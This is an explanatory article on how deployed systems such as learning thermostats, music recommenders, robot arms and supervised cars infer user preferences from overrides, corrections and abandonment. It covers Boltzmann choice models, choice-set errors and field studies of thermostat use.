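# Inferring user preferences from overrides, corrections and abandonment in deployed systems

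## What are overrides, corrections and abandonment, and why are they hard to read?

Many everyday products act on an estimate of what their users want. A thermostat chooses the evening temperature, a streaming service chooses the next song, and an AI assistant drafts an email. Users who dislike the result can usually respond, and many of these products record how they do so. Preference inference uses these records to improve the estimate. Much of the evidence comes from people overriding what a system has done, correcting its output or abandoning it.

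One household's log for one evening might hold four entries. At 19:40 someone raises the thermostat from 19 to 21 degrees. At 20:15 someone skips a song after four seconds. At 21:05 someone changes one sentence in an AI-drafted email and sends it, and at 21:30 someone closes an app.

None of these has an obvious meaning. The person who turned up the thermostat may like a warmer room than the schedule provides, may have come in soaked from the rain, or may believe that a higher number heats the room faster. The listener may hate the song, or may love it but have already heard it twice today. The user may have changed the sentence because it was too stiff, or because it proposed Tuesday for a meeting that had been moved to Thursday in a phone call the assistant had no access to. People close apps because they are fed up, have found what they came for, or were interrupted.

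### The signals and why systems use them

An *override* is a user's act that replaces or stops something the system did or was about to do, such as raising the thermostat or skipping a song. A *correction* changes the system's output and so shows an alternative, as when a user edits a draft or rephrases a request. The boundary between the two is loose, since a new thermostat setting also shows an alternative, though only a single number. *Abandonment* means leaving a task, session, feature or product before, or instead of, using it as its designers expected. This definition depends on the designers' expectations and not on the user's mood, so it covers both satisfied and disgusted users. The boundary between overrides and abandonment is also loose. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019), a release of Spotify listening logs, describes a listener who may intervene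 slightly, by skipping one track, or may stop using the recommender and move to a playlist of their own.

Researchers sort evidence about users into explicit and implicit feedback. *Explicit feedback* is a message that the user deliberately gives about what they want, such as a star rating or a click on "Not Interested". *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a system records during ordinary use and interprets as evidence of preference. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) points out that users may not know their behaviour is being used this way. Some do know, and skip or click in order to train the feed, which *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) calls intentional implicit feedback. Overrides and corrections don't fit neatly into either category. Someone who turns up a learning thermostat is deliberately telling it to make the room warmer now,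 but may not be saying anything about tomorrow, which is what the thermostat needs to predict.

The case for using such signals is mostly practical. Ratings are scarce because they interrupt people, and *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) describes the chance of getting explicit feedback from search users as very low for that reason. Behaviour is easy to collect in bulk. The few people who do rate things are also a skewed sample, since, as Li and colleagues note, they tend to be more expressive. Behaviour comes from real tasks with real stakes, and it predicts later behaviour well. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) accept all of this but argue that it is insufficient. They cite the recommender researcher Xavier Amatriain, who judged implicit signals better than explicit ones "almost always", based on his experience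 at Netflix and elsewhere.

Overrides are also attractive because they seem to provide negative feedback, since someone took the trouble to undo something. Designers usually treat implicit feedback as positive. A click or a completed purchase counts in an item's favour, but the absence of a click proves little. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) names the lack of clear negative feedback as a central difficulty of working with behavioural data. The case for reading an override as negative feedback is strongest in extreme situations. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, a doctoral thesis on learning goals from human behaviour, Milli (2022) imagines a person who switches a machine off in a panic to avert a disaster. The machine should stop, and it should also infer that whatever it was about to do was terrible. Most overrides are more like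 the two-degree thermostat change, which took little effort and had low stakes.

### What a log records and what it leaves out

A typical log holds what the system did, what the user did, when, and some context. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) lists the fields that ecobee's smart thermostats store every five minutes: the time, the setpoint (the target temperature), indoor and outdoor temperatures, how long the heating or cooling ran, motion sensor readings, and whether a schedule, an automatic feature or a person changed the setpoint. The Spotify release has a row for each track, with the hour, the kind of playlist, any pauses, and a coarse measure of how much of the track played. A four-second skip would probably appear only as a track "played very briefly".

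The logs don't record why the user acted. Spotify's rows have columns called "reason start" and "reason end", but these contain entries like "forward button" and "track done". An entry of "forward button" shows how the song ended, but not why the user pressed the button.

Logs are also a poor record of *exposure*, meaning whether the user saw or noticed an option they didn't choose. A shopper who never bought a particular kettle may never have come across it. In the email example, the sender changed one sentence and left nine alone, but she may have read only the first two of those nine, so a system that counts them all as approved could be wrong.

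An inference from a user's action also depends on the *choice set*, the options that the system assumes the user was choosing among. A thermostat log may show that someone chose 21 degrees over 19, but not that they could have put on a jumper or shut a window instead. Milli makes the choice set explicit by treating a correction or a press of the off switch as a choice from an *implicit* menu, and builds a probability model of choice on that menu. For the off switch, the menu is "turn it off" or "do nothing".

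Finally, a log may not show who acted. Kane and Sharma had data from about 27,000 homes but worked mainly with the 1,410 whose owners reported living alone, to avoid having to separate one occupant's behaviour from another's. Logged user actions may not even come from a person. *Genie* (2016), an office study, found setpoint changes that were logged as user actions but that no user could have made, including a jump of 12 degrees Fahrenheit that the thermostat did not allow.

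### Revealed preference

Economists have long had a formal way to infer preferences from choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to the chooser's mind. In the standard version, a person reveals a preference for *x* over *y* if she chooses *x* when *y* is also available. By that rule, the user in the thermostat entry prefers 21 to 19, because she chose 21 when 19 was available. The rule holds only if she knew her options and could choose freely among them.

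Knowledge fails often. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give the case of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best thing there. Her favourite may be on page two, so her click says nothing about how it compares. They also show how to rescue part of the inference. Suppose that she chooses *x* from a menu *S*, and that removing some other option *y* changes her choice:

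$$c(S) = x \quad \text{and} \quad c(S \setminus \{y\}) \neq x \quad \Rightarrow \quad x \succ y$$

Suppose a user chooses *x* from a menu but chooses something else when *y* is removed. If removing an option she had not noticed would not change what she notices, then she must have noticed *y*. She chose *x* anyway, so she prefers *x* to *y*. This inference requires choices from menus that differ by one item, and her preferences must stay the same between those choices. A thermostat offers the same temperatures every night, so it never provides the comparison.

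Behavior may also not reflect a free choice. Ekstrand and Willemsen observe that people may act as they do because they lack a meaningful alternative. They also cite a 2014 keynote in which Neil Hunt of Netflix admitted that the company's main measure, people watching films, could not distinguish a viewer who gets value from the service from one with an addiction.

### What "preference" means

An override can be misread because people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Two people may both want a room at 20 degrees, but the one who thinks a higher setting heats faster will set the thermostat to 25, so the log will show different settings for the same preference. This example supports those whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls mentalists, who take preferences to be states of mind that lead to choices only in combination with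 beliefs. Some economists instead hold roughly that a preference is whatever a person chooses. On that view, a system could hardly misread an override, though it could still fail to predict one.

*Preference* here means what a person would choose if informed, on reflection, and free of effort and steering by the system. This is the target of the inference, and a log never contains it directly. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) makes a related distinction between revealed preferences, which make sense of what people did, and normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. It also shows why behaviour alone cannot always reveal normative preferences. Suppose a person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present, and a task requires 4 units of effort and later brings 6 units of benefit. A week ahead, both are in the future, so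 the task looks worthwhile (−2 + 3 = 1). On the day, only the benefit is halved, and it does not (−4 + 3 = −1). Somebody who programs a frugal 19 degrees on Sunday and turns the dial up on Tuesday has chosen both settings, and may be in the same position.

Critics doubt that the words "on reflection" can settle which one counts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that such definitions assume a perfectly rational person inside the real one, whose preferences can be uncovered. They discuss an experiment in which students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake, even though the gap looks irrational. The objection is serious, especially for small matters of taste, where most overrides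 occur. It is weaker for plain errors of fact, such as the belief about heating speed. The dispute continues in *Like It or Not*, where Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems still has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

### Five explanations for one act

The possible causes of the evening's four entries fall into five groups, and they call for different responses.

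| Explanation | What happened at the thermostat | A sensible setting tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting preference | She likes 21 degrees on ordinary evenings | 21 |
| Passing circumstance | She came home wet and cold | 19 |
| Habit or convenience | She always nudges the dial on her way in, or the jumper was upstairs | Unclear; she may not care much |
| Misunderstanding of the system | She wanted 19 sooner and thought that 21 would speed things up | 19, with the heating on earlier |
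| Influence by the system | Weeks of warm automatic settings had accustomed her to heat | Disputed, since the system helped to produce the wish |

The simple reading is sometimes correct. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, and see no reason to look for another explanation. But there is also evidence for each of the other explanations. Passing states affect even choices about the future. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues recount, workers ordering a snack for the following week chose unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, than just after lunch. Convenience affects choices too. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default for their retirement plans. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% of employees were members when they had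 to opt in, compared with between 86% and 96% when they had to opt out. It is hard to believe that wishes about retirement differed by that much, so inferring them from enrolment would be an error. A system that takes an untouched default for approval will make the same error, and *Bsmooth* (2016), a study of ambiguous database queries, treats it as the central problem of implicit feedback, because a user who accepts the default may be satisfied, indifferent or lazy.

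The mistaken belief about heating speed is called the valve theory, and Kane and Sharma trace it to old radiators whose steam valves did work that way. They suggest that it may lie behind many of the manual changes in their data. Over half of the manual changes replaced a setting that the same user had entered earlier, so they overrode no automation. The system's influence is harder to see in a log, because its past actions shaped the recorded behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) warns that a recommender which ranks options by past choices inherits the biases in those choices and may amplify them through feedback loops.

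Engineers often assume they know what an override means. *CityLearn v2* (2024), which describes a simulator for building energy control, treats a departure from the thermostat's program as generally a sign of discomfort. Kane and Sharma assume the same of people who are at home, because about 60% of manual changes led to more energy use. That gives the assumption some support, but the other 40% could have come from people who were too warm, saving money or going to bed. A single override can also have several causes. A woman might turn up the heat because she is cold tonight, the dial is nearer than her jumper and she overestimates how fast the heating works, but the log will show only one entry.

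## How does a system turn an override into an estimate of preference?

A single log entry can have several explanations, but some make it more likely than others. If a thermostat holds a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit, someone who likes 74 will turn it up more often than someone who likes 71. Most methods for learning from overrides use that difference through ordinary Bayesian inference. They start with a list of candidate preferences, each with a starting probability. They calculate how likely the recorded act would be under each candidate, then raise the probability of the candidates that made the act likely. Calculating that likelihood is the hard part, because it requires a model of how a person with a given preference behaves.

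### The choice model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general version of this model, written for robots. They represent a candidate preference as a *reward function* $r$, which scores each thing the robot might do, with higher scores for things the person wants more. They treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, the *choice set* $C$. Usually nobody showed the person these options, so the designer has to guess them.

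One complication is that the options may not be robot behaviours. Pressing an off switch has no reward in itself. The model therefore includes a *grounding function* $\psi$, which maps each option onto the behaviour it leads to. Pressing the switch maps onto the robot staying where it is for the rest of the task, and leaving the switch alone maps onto the robot finishing what it had planned. The probability that the person picks option $a$ is then

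$$P(a \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(a))}}{\sum_{a' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(a'))}}$$

Each option gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and its probability of being chosen is its share of the total weight. Researchers usually call this the Boltzmann rule.

The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one of two options is better by 2 units of reward. With $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, with $\beta = 0.5$ she picks the better option 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ she picks it 88% of the time. In the limit of infinite $\beta$ she never makes a mistake, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as all the others. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming only that a person's choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option. A wider margin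 gives a lower $\beta$.

Choices alone can't determine both $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly looks the same as a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

The update is Bayes' rule. The new probability of each candidate is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to the observed choice:

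$$P(r \mid a) \propto P(a \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

Different acts fit the same formula because they are choices from different sets.

| What the person does | Options the model assumes | Comparison it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every path the person could have shown | The path shown against all other paths |
| Pushes the robot mid-task | Every push possible at that moment | The path after this push against the paths after other pushes |
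| Switches the robot off | Press the switch or do nothing | Stopping now against carrying on as planned |

The choice set, meaning the options a person could have chosen from, determines what a system can learn from her act. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. The robot can infer from a demonstration that the person wants it to reach the far corner, because some of the paths she could have shown end elsewhere. It can't infer this from a push, because every path that a push could have produced ends in that corner.

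To combine several acts, the system multiplies their probabilities. It can also learn from which kind of act the person chose. Somebody who hits the off switch could have nudged the robot or spoken to it instead, so her choice of the most drastic option suggests that the robot's plan was very bad. Milli develops this idea in her thesis and calls it meta-choice.

### A thermostat with three possible users

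The effect of effort is easiest to see with numbers. A thermostat is set to 70°F. The user's ideal temperature is 70, 72 or 74, and the system starts out thinking these equally likely. Overriding gains her one unit for each degree of error it removes, and it costs her $c$ units of time and attention. The system records only whether she overrode. Her choice set has two options, and with $\beta = 1$ the Boltzmann rule reduces to the logistic function:

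$$P(\text{override}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{gain} - c)}}$$

Suppose $c = 1$, as for a dial within reach of the sofa. A user whose ideal is 72 gains 2 by overriding and loses 1 to the effort, so she overrides with probability 0.73 and stays silent with probability 0.27. For ideals of 70 and 74, the probabilities of silence are 0.73 and 0.05. Dividing each probability of silence by their sum gives the system's new beliefs after an evening with no override, which are 0.70 for 70 degrees, 0.26 for 72 and 0.05 for 74. The same steps give the rest of the table, where $c = 4$ might represent an app whose password the user has forgotten.

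| User's ideal | Chance of override, $c=1$ | Belief after silence | Belief after override | Chance of override, $c=4$ | Belief after silence | Belief after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 72°F | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 74°F | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

When overriding is harder, an override is stronger evidence and silence is weaker evidence. An override raises the system's average estimate from 72 degrees to 72.7 with the easy dial, but to 73.5 with the awkward app, because only someone who is quite uncomfortable would bother to use the app. Silence lowers the estimate to 70.7 with the dial, but only to 71.6 with the app. However large $c$ gets, an override can't raise the probability of 74 above 0.87 in this model, because even a user who is happy with 70 will very occasionally touch the controls.

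The system needs to know $c$ to make this estimate, but it can't determine $c$ from one evening's record. A designer who assumes $c = 4$ when it is really 1 will conclude from an override that there is a 78% chance the user wants 74, when the correct figure is 49%. A redesign of the app could also change $c$, and therefore what can be inferred from an override, without changing anyone's preferences. In this example, lowering $c$ from 4 to 1 raises the share of evenings with an override from 21% to 65%, which an engineer might easily mistake for a rise in dissatisfaction.

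Silence is even weaker evidence if nobody may be home. Suppose the house is empty on half of all evenings, whatever the user's ideal. An override still leads to the same beliefs, since someone must have been there to make it. But with the easy dial ($c = 1$), a silent evening now gives beliefs of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26 instead of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.05, which makes it about as uninformative as a silent evening with the awkward app.

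Over several evenings, the estimate also depends on how the absences are spread. If each evening is a separate coin toss between home and away, ten silent evenings in a row raise the probability that the ideal is 70 to 95%. If the only uncertainty is whether the household left for a ten-day holiday, the same ten evenings leave that probability at 34%, almost exactly where it started. In the holiday case, a system that treats the evenings as independent evidence will be overconfident.

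### Learning from a push

The best-known use of this model in robotics is learning from people who push a robot's arm while it is working. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that the push is evidence about how the robot should do the task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) set out the full method in *Physical Interaction as Communication*.

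A robot is carrying a cup of coffee to a table, and someone pushes its arm downwards. The robot describes any path by a few *features*, such as its length and how close it keeps the cup to the table. The weight the person gives each feature is unknown to the robot. The person's reward is the weighted sum of the features minus a penalty for her own effort, which corresponds to $c$ in the thermostat example. The robot then goes through four steps.

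1. It works out the path that the person seems to want, by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push.
2. It totals the features along the bent path and along the planned one.
3. It raises the weight of each feature that scores higher on the bent path, and lowers the others.
4. It replans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

With $\hat\theta$ for the estimated weights, $F$ for the feature totals and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the third step is

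$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(F_{\text{bent path}} - F_{\text{planned path}}\big)$$

If the bent path scores 0.6 for closeness to the table, the planned path scores 0.4, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the weight on closeness goes up by 0.1. Because the robot changes its weights and not only its path, a push away from one obstacle also makes it keep its distance from the next.

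Losey and colleagues tested this with ten people and a seven-jointed robot arm. The arm started each task with the wrong weights, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or swung it over a laptop. People spent less effort and less time correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that merely gave way. However, the researchers had chosen the right behaviour and demonstrated it to the participants beforehand, so the experiment shows that people can teach a known goal by pushing but didn't test whether unprompted pushes reveal people's own wishes.

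Pushes are also imprecise. Someone who pushes the cup down may tilt it as well, and the robot will learn that she likes it tilted. Losey and colleagues address this by updating only the feature that the push changed most. In simulations with a user who kept accidentally pulling the cup towards herself, this cut the number of time steps that needed correcting from 5.24 to 3.56. The method assumes that people fix one thing at a time. The original method also treats successive pushes as independent evidence, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that they are often connected, since people may need several pushes to convey one preference.

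This update rule leaves the weights unchanged when nobody pushes, because the bent path and the planned path are then the same and their difference is zero. The thermostat example suggests that this discards information, at least when someone is watching and could easily step in.

### Takeovers and "good enough"

Supervised driving is such a case. A person watches a car drive itself and takes the wheel when she doesn't like what it does. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) use both when the driver takes over and how she then steers. They assume that some combinations of situation and action are "good enough", and that the driver leaves the car alone while it stays within them and takes over as soon as it doesn't.

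The learning algorithm gives every combination of situation and action a cost score. Stretches of driving that the driver let pass must score below a threshold, and the stretch just before a takeover must score above it, because something there made her step in. While she is driving, her action must have a lower cost score than every alternative. The algorithm therefore treats a lack of intervention as evidence that the car's driving was acceptable, not that it matched what the driver would have done.

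The designer has to decide how many of the steps before an override to count as bad. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, because their car planned that far ahead. They tested their method on a right turn with a one-tenth-scale car, comparing it with HG-DAgger, an earlier method that learns only from what the person does while in control. HG-DAgger stopped crashing sooner, after 560 steps against 1,120, but it ended up weaving, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 against 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for a human driver. Its training data consisted mostly of emergency swerves and included none of the smooth driving that nobody interrupted. This is good evidence that a lack of intervention can be worth learning from, although it comes from one expert whom the researchers had told to intervene as consistently as possible.

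In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the supervisor stepped in. The car learned more slowly when she almost never stepped in, and also when she stepped in at every flaw, because then it never got into situations it could learn from.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the cost of intervening explicitly, with a formula close to the thermostat one. A person takes over when her own action would be better than the one she *expects* from the robot by more than a cost $c$. The expectation matters because she has to decide before the robot moves. She will grab the controls if she thinks it is about to hit a glass jar, but may not bother if the jar is plastic. Similarly, a resident who thinks the heating is about to come on will leave the thermostat alone even though she is cold, so her inaction partly reflects her trust in the system. Given the same number of interventions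 to learn from, MILE performed as well as or better than the methods it was compared with in all four simulated tasks. The test favoured MILE because the simulated people intervened according to the model it assumes.

Other current methods use takeovers differently. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two of them. RLIF applies a penalty when a takeover starts and doesn't assume that the person then acts well. Sirius uses takeovers both as examples to copy and as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over the steps before the takeover and makes it smaller for earlier steps, which are less certain to have contributed to the takeover.

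*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against real behaviour, and several failed. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a separate near-optimal controller for each task and used it to score every step. By that measure, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. People stepped in after progress had stalled or gone backwards for a while. Their corrections were also worse than their demonstrations, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as gripping an object from the other side.

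The researchers then built a simulated person who intervenes when progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold. This simulated person ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did, which the older models failed to do. The study was small, with eight participants and six algorithms, and the researchers tuned the threshold on human data. Still, the finding is a problem for any method that treats an override as an objection to the latest action. It also suggests that someone in the thermostat log who turns the dial up at 19:40 may be content with the setpoint but tired of waiting an hour for the room to reach it.

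Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as hints about what to try. They give the robot a bonus for exploring near the corrections instead of making it copy them. On real robots, this raised success rates by 10 to 50 percentage points over other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

Takeovers also differ in purpose. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that pulling a robot back from danger teaches it something different from showing it how to finish the job, and that a log should record which one the person was doing. It adds that a drop in takeovers doesn't prove that a robot has improved, because failures may have risen at the same time. Supervisors may stop taking over because they are satisfied or because they have given up, and a count of takeovers can't distinguish the two.

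### When the assumed options are wrong

All these methods compare what the person did with what she could have done, but the system has to guess what she could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when that guess is wrong. In its opening example, a supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only one, which has flashy packaging, a higher price and fewer peanuts, and she buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will infer that she likes all three features.

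A thermostat can make the same error. Suppose the wall unit has only two buttons, 64 and 74, and the user presses 74. Her ideal is again 70, 72 or 74, each degree of error lowers her utility by one unit, and $\beta$ is 1. If the system wrongly assumes that she could have picked 70, 72 or 74, it becomes 88% sure that she wants 74. With the true choice set, it should have learned almost nothing, because 74 is closer than 64 to all three possible ideals. The correct probabilities for 70, 72 and 74 are 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35.

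Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in small grid worlds where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. The robot assumes a set of routes that the person could have chosen from. The simulations varied whether this set was too small, too large or partly different from the true one, and whether the person had access to the best route. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true set. Median regret was zero in every class of error, so many errors did no harm. Errors were dangerous when the best route was missing from the person's options and the robot's set also lacked some of the options she did have. Mean regret was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of her options.

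A robot can learn the opposite of a person's preference if it is wrong about which options she had. For example, a person may have only two routes, both through lava, and pick the one with slightly less. If the robot's list of her options leaves out the worse route and includes several shorter, safer ones that she didn't have, her choice is the worst on the list. The robot then infers that she prefers long routes through lava.

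The researchers suggest assuming a choice set that is too large rather than too small, because this makes a reversal less likely. That is sensible protection against the worst case, but it can still lead to mistakes, as it did when the peanut robot and the two-button thermostat assumed too many options. The researchers also drew most of the choice sets in their simulations at random, while real people miss options for particular reasons, such as dull packaging or a menu three screens deep. The robot can detect one kind of error. If the person does something that the robot's set doesn't contain, the set must be wrong, and the robot should fall back on some safe behaviour.

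### When the mistakes aren't random

The Boltzmann rule allows only for random mistakes that become rarer as they become more serious. These mistakes average out over time, but systematic ones don't, and when mistakes are systematic, more data makes the estimate worse.

Suppose a user's ideal temperature is 70 degrees, but she believes that a higher setting heats a room faster (the valve theory). She comes home to a cold house every evening and turns the dial up. With $c = 1$, the model predicts that a person whose ideal is 70 will override on 27% of evenings. After ten overrides in ten evenings, it assigns a probability of 93% to an ideal of 74 and about three in a million to her true ideal. With a lower $\beta$, the estimate would move more slowly, but still in the wrong direction.

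Several recent proposals replace the single noise setting with something closer to the cause of the error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with people choosing between pairs of AI outputs, and lets $\beta$ vary from choice to choice so that those which are probably biased count for less. This helps only if the system can identify those choices. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes odd behaviour to imperfect memory and infers hidden facts about the person on that basis. That might suit someone who forgets that she has already turned the heating up. It wouldn't help with the valve theory, because the method assumes that the person understands how the world around her works.

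New users pose a different problem because they are still finding out what suits them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if a system knows only that a person does nearly as well as possible in the long run, watching her will reveal her favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how she ranks the rest. A thermostat that can't give her the favourite because it has to save energy needs that ranking. The system can recover the ranking with the Boltzmann rule, but the rule assumes that she already knows the value of every option, which a new user doesn't.

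Temptation can make it impossible to infer preferences from overrides alone. Milli analyses a person who first decides which options to have available and later gives in to one of them, like someone who wants to save on heating on Sunday but turns up the thermostat on Tuesday. She proves that a system that ignores temptation can't recover the Sunday preferences from the Tuesday choices, however many it records. A system can recover them by asking the person to compare menus of options, such as a thermostat that goes up to 75 and one that stops at 70.

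Logging what users do after an override can sometimes clarify what they prefer. Two people might both turn the thermostat up to 74 degrees every evening. One likes 74, and the other wants 70 but believes the valve theory, that a higher setting heats the room faster. A log of only that first change can't distinguish them. But the second person will probably turn the dial back down once the room reaches 70, and a log that included that change would show the difference.

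## What do thermostat overrides say about what people want?

Thermostats are a good test of these inferences because many log every change, and researchers have asked some owners why they made those changes.

### What a learning thermostat learns

A learning thermostat treats each manual change as a sample of what someone wants at that hour. Michael Mozer tested an early version by running adaptive systems in his own home for several months. Yang and Newman (2013) report in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* that he concluded such a house has to show its occupants how it works, so they know what to do when it fails.

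The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, brought the idea to the American mass market. Its makers didn't publish the algorithm, but the device built a first schedule from about a week of manual changes and kept adapting it as people made more. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had installed one. In ten of the households, someone also kept a diary for three weeks.

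One man was pleased with his Nest thermostat in February 2012 but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked hot weather, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The Nest treated this as a new daily routine, and he complained that "we don't live by the clock." The thermostat had the time and size of the change but no information about guests.

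Another participant had the opposite problem and called the Nest "arrogant" because it changed the temperature one evening after they had set it to 75 degrees Fahrenheit and wanted it to stay there. An override doesn't show how long the person wants the new setting to last, so the Nest could keep it for too long or too short a time.

The Nest worked better for people with steady habits. Nine participants said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular schedules or consistent temperatures. Eight said it learned badly. The same rule for interpreting overrides can therefore work in one home and fail in another.

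Some people changed their behaviour once they understood the rule. One participant adjusted his Nest constantly in the first week "because it was fun to do", and then found a learned schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. The choice model in the previous section would lead to wrong conclusions about him in both periods. In the first week he enjoyed overriding, so the effort cost $c$ was, if anything, negative, and his changes were weak evidence of discomfort. Afterwards he had a reason to put up with a slightly cold evening, because the Nest might repeat any change daily, so leaving the thermostat alone became weaker evidence that he was comfortable.

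The Nest made it easier for other people to correct the temperature too. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt at home, even in summer, instead of raising the temperature. With the Nest, she could change it from her phone. Another participant turned up the heat from bed with an iPad. Both would have produced more overrides without necessarily wanting a different temperature from before.

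Participants also guessed at what their corrections had taught the device. The Nest switched to an economical setting after its motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. One man kept pressing the thermostat to show he was still at home. When the feature later stopped switching on, he suspected he had pressed it too often. Months later he decided the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. Yang and Newman propose letting people mark a change as an exception.

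### How soon people override

Kane and Sharma had no interviews, but their ecobee logs show how quickly people adjust the thermostat. The occupants they studied most closely, who lived alone, changed the setting 0.9 times a day on average. For each manual change, the researchers measured the time since the previous setpoint change, keeping only gaps under two hours in which the motion sensors suggested that someone had been home throughout.

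People made bigger changes to the thermostat sooner. Among changes that called for more heating or cooling, half of the 2-degree ones came within 28 minutes, and half of the 8-degree ones came within 15. Kane and Sharma take the size of a change as a measure of discomfort, so they conclude that people who are more uncomfortable act faster.

That is plausible, but a bigger cut doesn't make a house cool faster at first. If a schedule lowers the heating by 2 degrees in one home and by 8 in an identical one, the heating goes off in both, and both cool at the same rate until they have lost 2 degrees. For the first quarter of an hour, the two rooms may feel much the same. The person facing the 8-degree cut might still act sooner because she has seen the number on the display. About a quarter of manual changes came within ten minutes of the previous change, and Kane and Sharma attribute these fast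 responses to people who see or hear the thermostat change, or know that it is about to. These people are objecting to discomfort they expect, and they could be wrong about it.

The measurements also depend on knowing who was at home. Kane and Sharma cite tests in which motion sensors of this type detected people only 33% of the time they were present. To compensate, they filled in gaps of up to 30 minutes, which is reasonable, but the measured times would be shorter if they had filled none and longer if they had filled longer gaps.

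A 2025 Northeastern University dissertation, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, proposes that discomfort builds up over time until a person acts. If so, being 1 degree too cold for two hours might lead to the same override as being 4 degrees too cold for half an hour. The dissertation uses data from 634 thermostats, each with at least 25 manual changes, to compare this theory with two others, in which people act as soon as the temperature leaves their comfort zone or after a fixed delay. The build-up theory predicted the timing of changes better by one statistical measure, but all three did about equally well by another.

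If the theory is right, a system shouldn't infer much from the exact temperature at which someone overrides, because they may already have been uncomfortable for an hour. The people supervising robot arms in the previous section behaved similarly, stepping in only after progress had stalled for a while. The dissertation also finds that people make some overrides out of habit, whatever the temperature, which adds noise to any estimate of comfort.

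### Do people think a thermostat is a valve?

In a 1986 paper, Willett Kempton contrasted the valve theory, in which a higher thermostat setting heats a room faster, with the feedback theory, in which the thermostat is a switch that keeps the heating on until the room reaches the target temperature. The feedback theory is correct for most American homes.

Kane and Sharma looked for signs of the valve theory in their logs. After an initial manual change, about 20% of users made more than one further change in a row, 52% made exactly one, and 28% made none within an hour. They associate the first group with the valve theory and think the second group understood the thermostat but misjudged what would feel comfortable. They point out that these shares roughly match earlier research, which estimated that about 30% of people hold the valve theory.

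The match is weak evidence that people believe the valve theory. Someone who believes it will probably turn the dial back down once the room is warm, but repeated changes can have other causes. A person who goes from 68 to 69, then 70, then 71 is looking for a comfortable temperature, whereas a believer in the valve theory would have gone straight to 80. Another person may turn the heating up when she sits down and lower it when she starts cooking. Kane and Sharma acknowledge that overshooting could come from a poor sense of one's own comfort, and they had no survey to separate the explanations.

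These repeated changes matter for preference inference even if the valve theory explains few of them. As mentioned earlier, over half of all manual changes replaced a setting the user had entered before. Many entries in a thermostat log are therefore attempts to find the right setting, and a system that learns from each one separately will also learn from the mistakes. The last setting of an evening is probably a better guide than the first, although the person may just have fallen asleep before changing it again.

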